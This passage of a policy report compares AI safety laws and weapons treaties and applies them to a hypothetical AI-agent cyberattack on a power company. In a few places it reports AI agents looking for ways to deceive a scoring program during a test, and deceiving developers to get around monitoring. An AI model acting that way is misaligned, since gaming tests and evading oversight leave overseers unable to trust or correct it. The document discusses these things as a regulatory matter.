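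President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. This also ended the lower limit for biological models. Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model Evo, came out a month later and took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is 20 times the order's biological limit but a fiftieth of its general limit. California and New York have since adopted the general limit without a lower one for biology.

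### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

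Developers that follow the code's safety chapter must always consider four risks. The first is that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to cause or much more damaging. The second is that it enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. The other two are loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

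The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros for any of them. This makes it harder to apply mechanically than a law with a numerical threshold, but a developer can't dismiss a danger just because the likely damage is slightly below a limit.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore keeps its duties under the Act even if an army also uses the model, but a targeting system that the army builds around the model is exempt.

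### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. To count, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident also has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

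- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These limits are easy to check but measure ability only indirectly. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, below both the Californian and European limits.

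"Expert-level" assistance differs from uplift. Help that any second-year student could give may be crucial to a novice, while expert-level information adds nothing for an expert who already knows it. The law partly accounts for this difference by excluding information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Information available only from other AI models is not excluded, so new model releases do not widen the exclusion. It is unclear how the exclusion applies when a model turns 20 scattered papers into one clear explanation, which is close to what worried OpenAI about GPT-4.

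California also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful US military operation can't be a catastrophic risk under this law. The law could cover autonomous weapons only indirectly, if their killings counted as murder without human oversight. A criminal group's drone that selected its own targets might qualify, but only if it ran on a covered model and killed or seriously injured more than 50 people in one incident.

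New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the limit at 100 people and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law drops the ban. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

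Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day. The law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits. The audits do not start until 2028.

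None of the three states bans a capability. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Developers also have to follow the framework they publish, which makes their voluntary thresholds partly enforceable, though they can still change them.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced models, on 2 June 2026. It focuses on cybersecurity and uses the term "covered frontier model". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies and can give the government access to the model for testing.

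All of this is voluntary. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement stops short of licensing or required clearance.

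Letting an official decide has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because the official can examine what a model does and adjust the standard as models improve. But outsiders may be unable to check the decision, and a developer can decline to let the government test its model.

### An attack on a power company

Suppose an AI agent attacks an American power company without meaningful human oversight and causes $2 billion of damage but no deaths. The agent's developer is large enough for the state laws to apply and sells the model in Europe. The table shows how each text would treat the attack.

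| Text | Does the attack fit the definition? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, because the attack shows a powerful cyber capability | Nothing now; the order required regular reports to the government |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as cyber offence | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Probably, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Report the incident within 15 days |
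| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Report the incident within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Probably the same as California | Report the incident; have independent audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the NSA director's view of the model, not on the damage | Nothing; testing is voluntary |

In the three states, damage alone can be enough even if nobody dies, but the type of damage matters. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also refers to "damage to, or loss of, property". If $800 million of the total is ruined equipment and the other $1.2 billion is sales that shops and factories lost during the blackout, the property damage may be below the limit. New York's original wording covered financial losses more clearly.

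How incidents are counted also matters. If the agent did $500 million of damage to each of four companies, the developer could argue that these were four incidents, each below the limit. A regulator could reply that they were a single incident because one agent carried them out as part of one campaign.

The cyberattack clause applies only if humans did not meaningfully oversee the attack. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the operators spent minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude hours. If the people behind the power company attack did the same, a court might find their oversight meaningful, and the clause would not apply even though the damage and the model's contribution would be the same. This exclusion makes some sense because criminal law already covers people who direct an attack. But these state laws are meant to make developers examine what their models can do, and attackers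 who supervise an agent carefully may well do more damage than those who don't.

The developer would face only mild penalties in any case. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the damage in this example, and it applies to failures to meet the law's own duties, such as reporting. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The power company would have to rely on ordinary liability law to recover its losses.

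Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 might have done more to prevent the attack. If the developer had taken part and the power company had been among the operators with early access, the company could have used the model to look for flaws in its own systems, though thirty days is not long for repairing industrial equipment.

Developers must also report some much less damaging incidents to the authorities. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, under the New York law these include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and does not come from a test designed to draw it out. California has a similar rule. The Hugging Face attack arguably fits, because OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to deceive a scoring program during a test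 meant to measure something else.

### Treaties on biological and cyber weapons

If a government had ordered the attack on the power company, it might have broken international law. Most weapons treaties don't mention AI models, and their strength varies widely between cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of pathogens, it covers a new virus designed by an AI model if a state wants it as a weapon. It still allows work on a vaccine against that virus.

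No international body checks whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has filled this role for chemical weapons since 1997. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, a report on General Assembly votes in 2024, describes the verified destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities. Even so, the organisation could not accept Syria's declaration as complete. In the same session, the Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on strengthening the biological convention, and raised the idea of an international agency.

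No treaty bans cyberweapons as a class. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force can apply to a cyberattack with serious enough effects, and the laws of war protect civilians from cyberattacks as well as physical attacks. In 2015, UN members endorsed a voluntary rule against using cyberattacks to damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. Cybercrime treaties require states to outlaw hacking, but they are aimed at criminals and do not stop governments from building cyberweapons.

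A ban on cyberweapons modelled on the ban on biological weapons would be difficult to write. Banning possession of exploits would also hurt defenders, and inspectors could not count copies of a file the way they count shells. Rules about targets and effects are more practical. For example, a rule against attacking power companies would apply whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

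### The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Separate protocols to the convention restrict weapons such as mines and ban blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that existing humanitarian law also applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A new protocol would add rules specific to autonomous weapons, so a state could break it by using a prohibited system even if no strike had gone wrong.

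The chair of a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work (United Nations, 2026). The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says the text defines these weapons and is a first step towards talks on a treaty. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC wrote that the August draft reflected real areas of agreement.

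Few countries openly oppose negotiations. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution urging them. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The vote was in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December.

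The previous year's resolution asked only for work on the elements of an agreement, with a view to later negotiations, and passed the committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support in the committee therefore grew slightly even though the later resolution made a stronger request.

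However, General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate, and the convention works by consensus. The five opponents in the October vote were less than 3% of those voting, but any one member of the convention can block a protocol.

Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted a one-year process. Excélsior reports that China supports a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", a position that a French researcher calls calculated ambiguity.

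The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries had backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

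Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, because the experts now have to develop an actual agreement. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028 in the same way.

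Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could instead negotiate it outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Other governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either of those treaties. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to use them. It might still discourage exports and make using the weapons politically damaging.

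The content of a treaty is also in dispute. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Neither ban would clearly cover a decision-support system like Maven if an officer approves every strike. The General Assembly has addressed one form of decision support separately. According to the United Nations, it adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with France, Israel and Russia among those opposed.

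### Between developers and states

Laws on AI models mostly regulate the companies that develop them, while weapons treaties bind states, so a case can involve both a powerful model and a dangerous weapon without any specific rule connecting them.

If an army builds an autonomous weapon around an open-weight model, California's law excludes lawful use of it by the US government, and the EU's AI Act excludes the finished system if it is used exclusively for military purposes. The laws of war apply, but no treaty yet sets special limits on such a weapon. If a small foreign company releases a model that helps novices with biology, the state laws may not cover it because the company is too small, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not bind companies directly.

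The Biological Weapons Convention partly reaches private developers, through national law. It requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to have laws that keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A government could reasonably conclude that these duties now include rules for AI models, but neither text mentions AI models, and no inspection body exists to hold governments to that reading. A protocol on autonomous weapons would also depend on national law. A developer in a country that had joined it could sell a model for a prohibited weapon unless that country's law forbade the sale.
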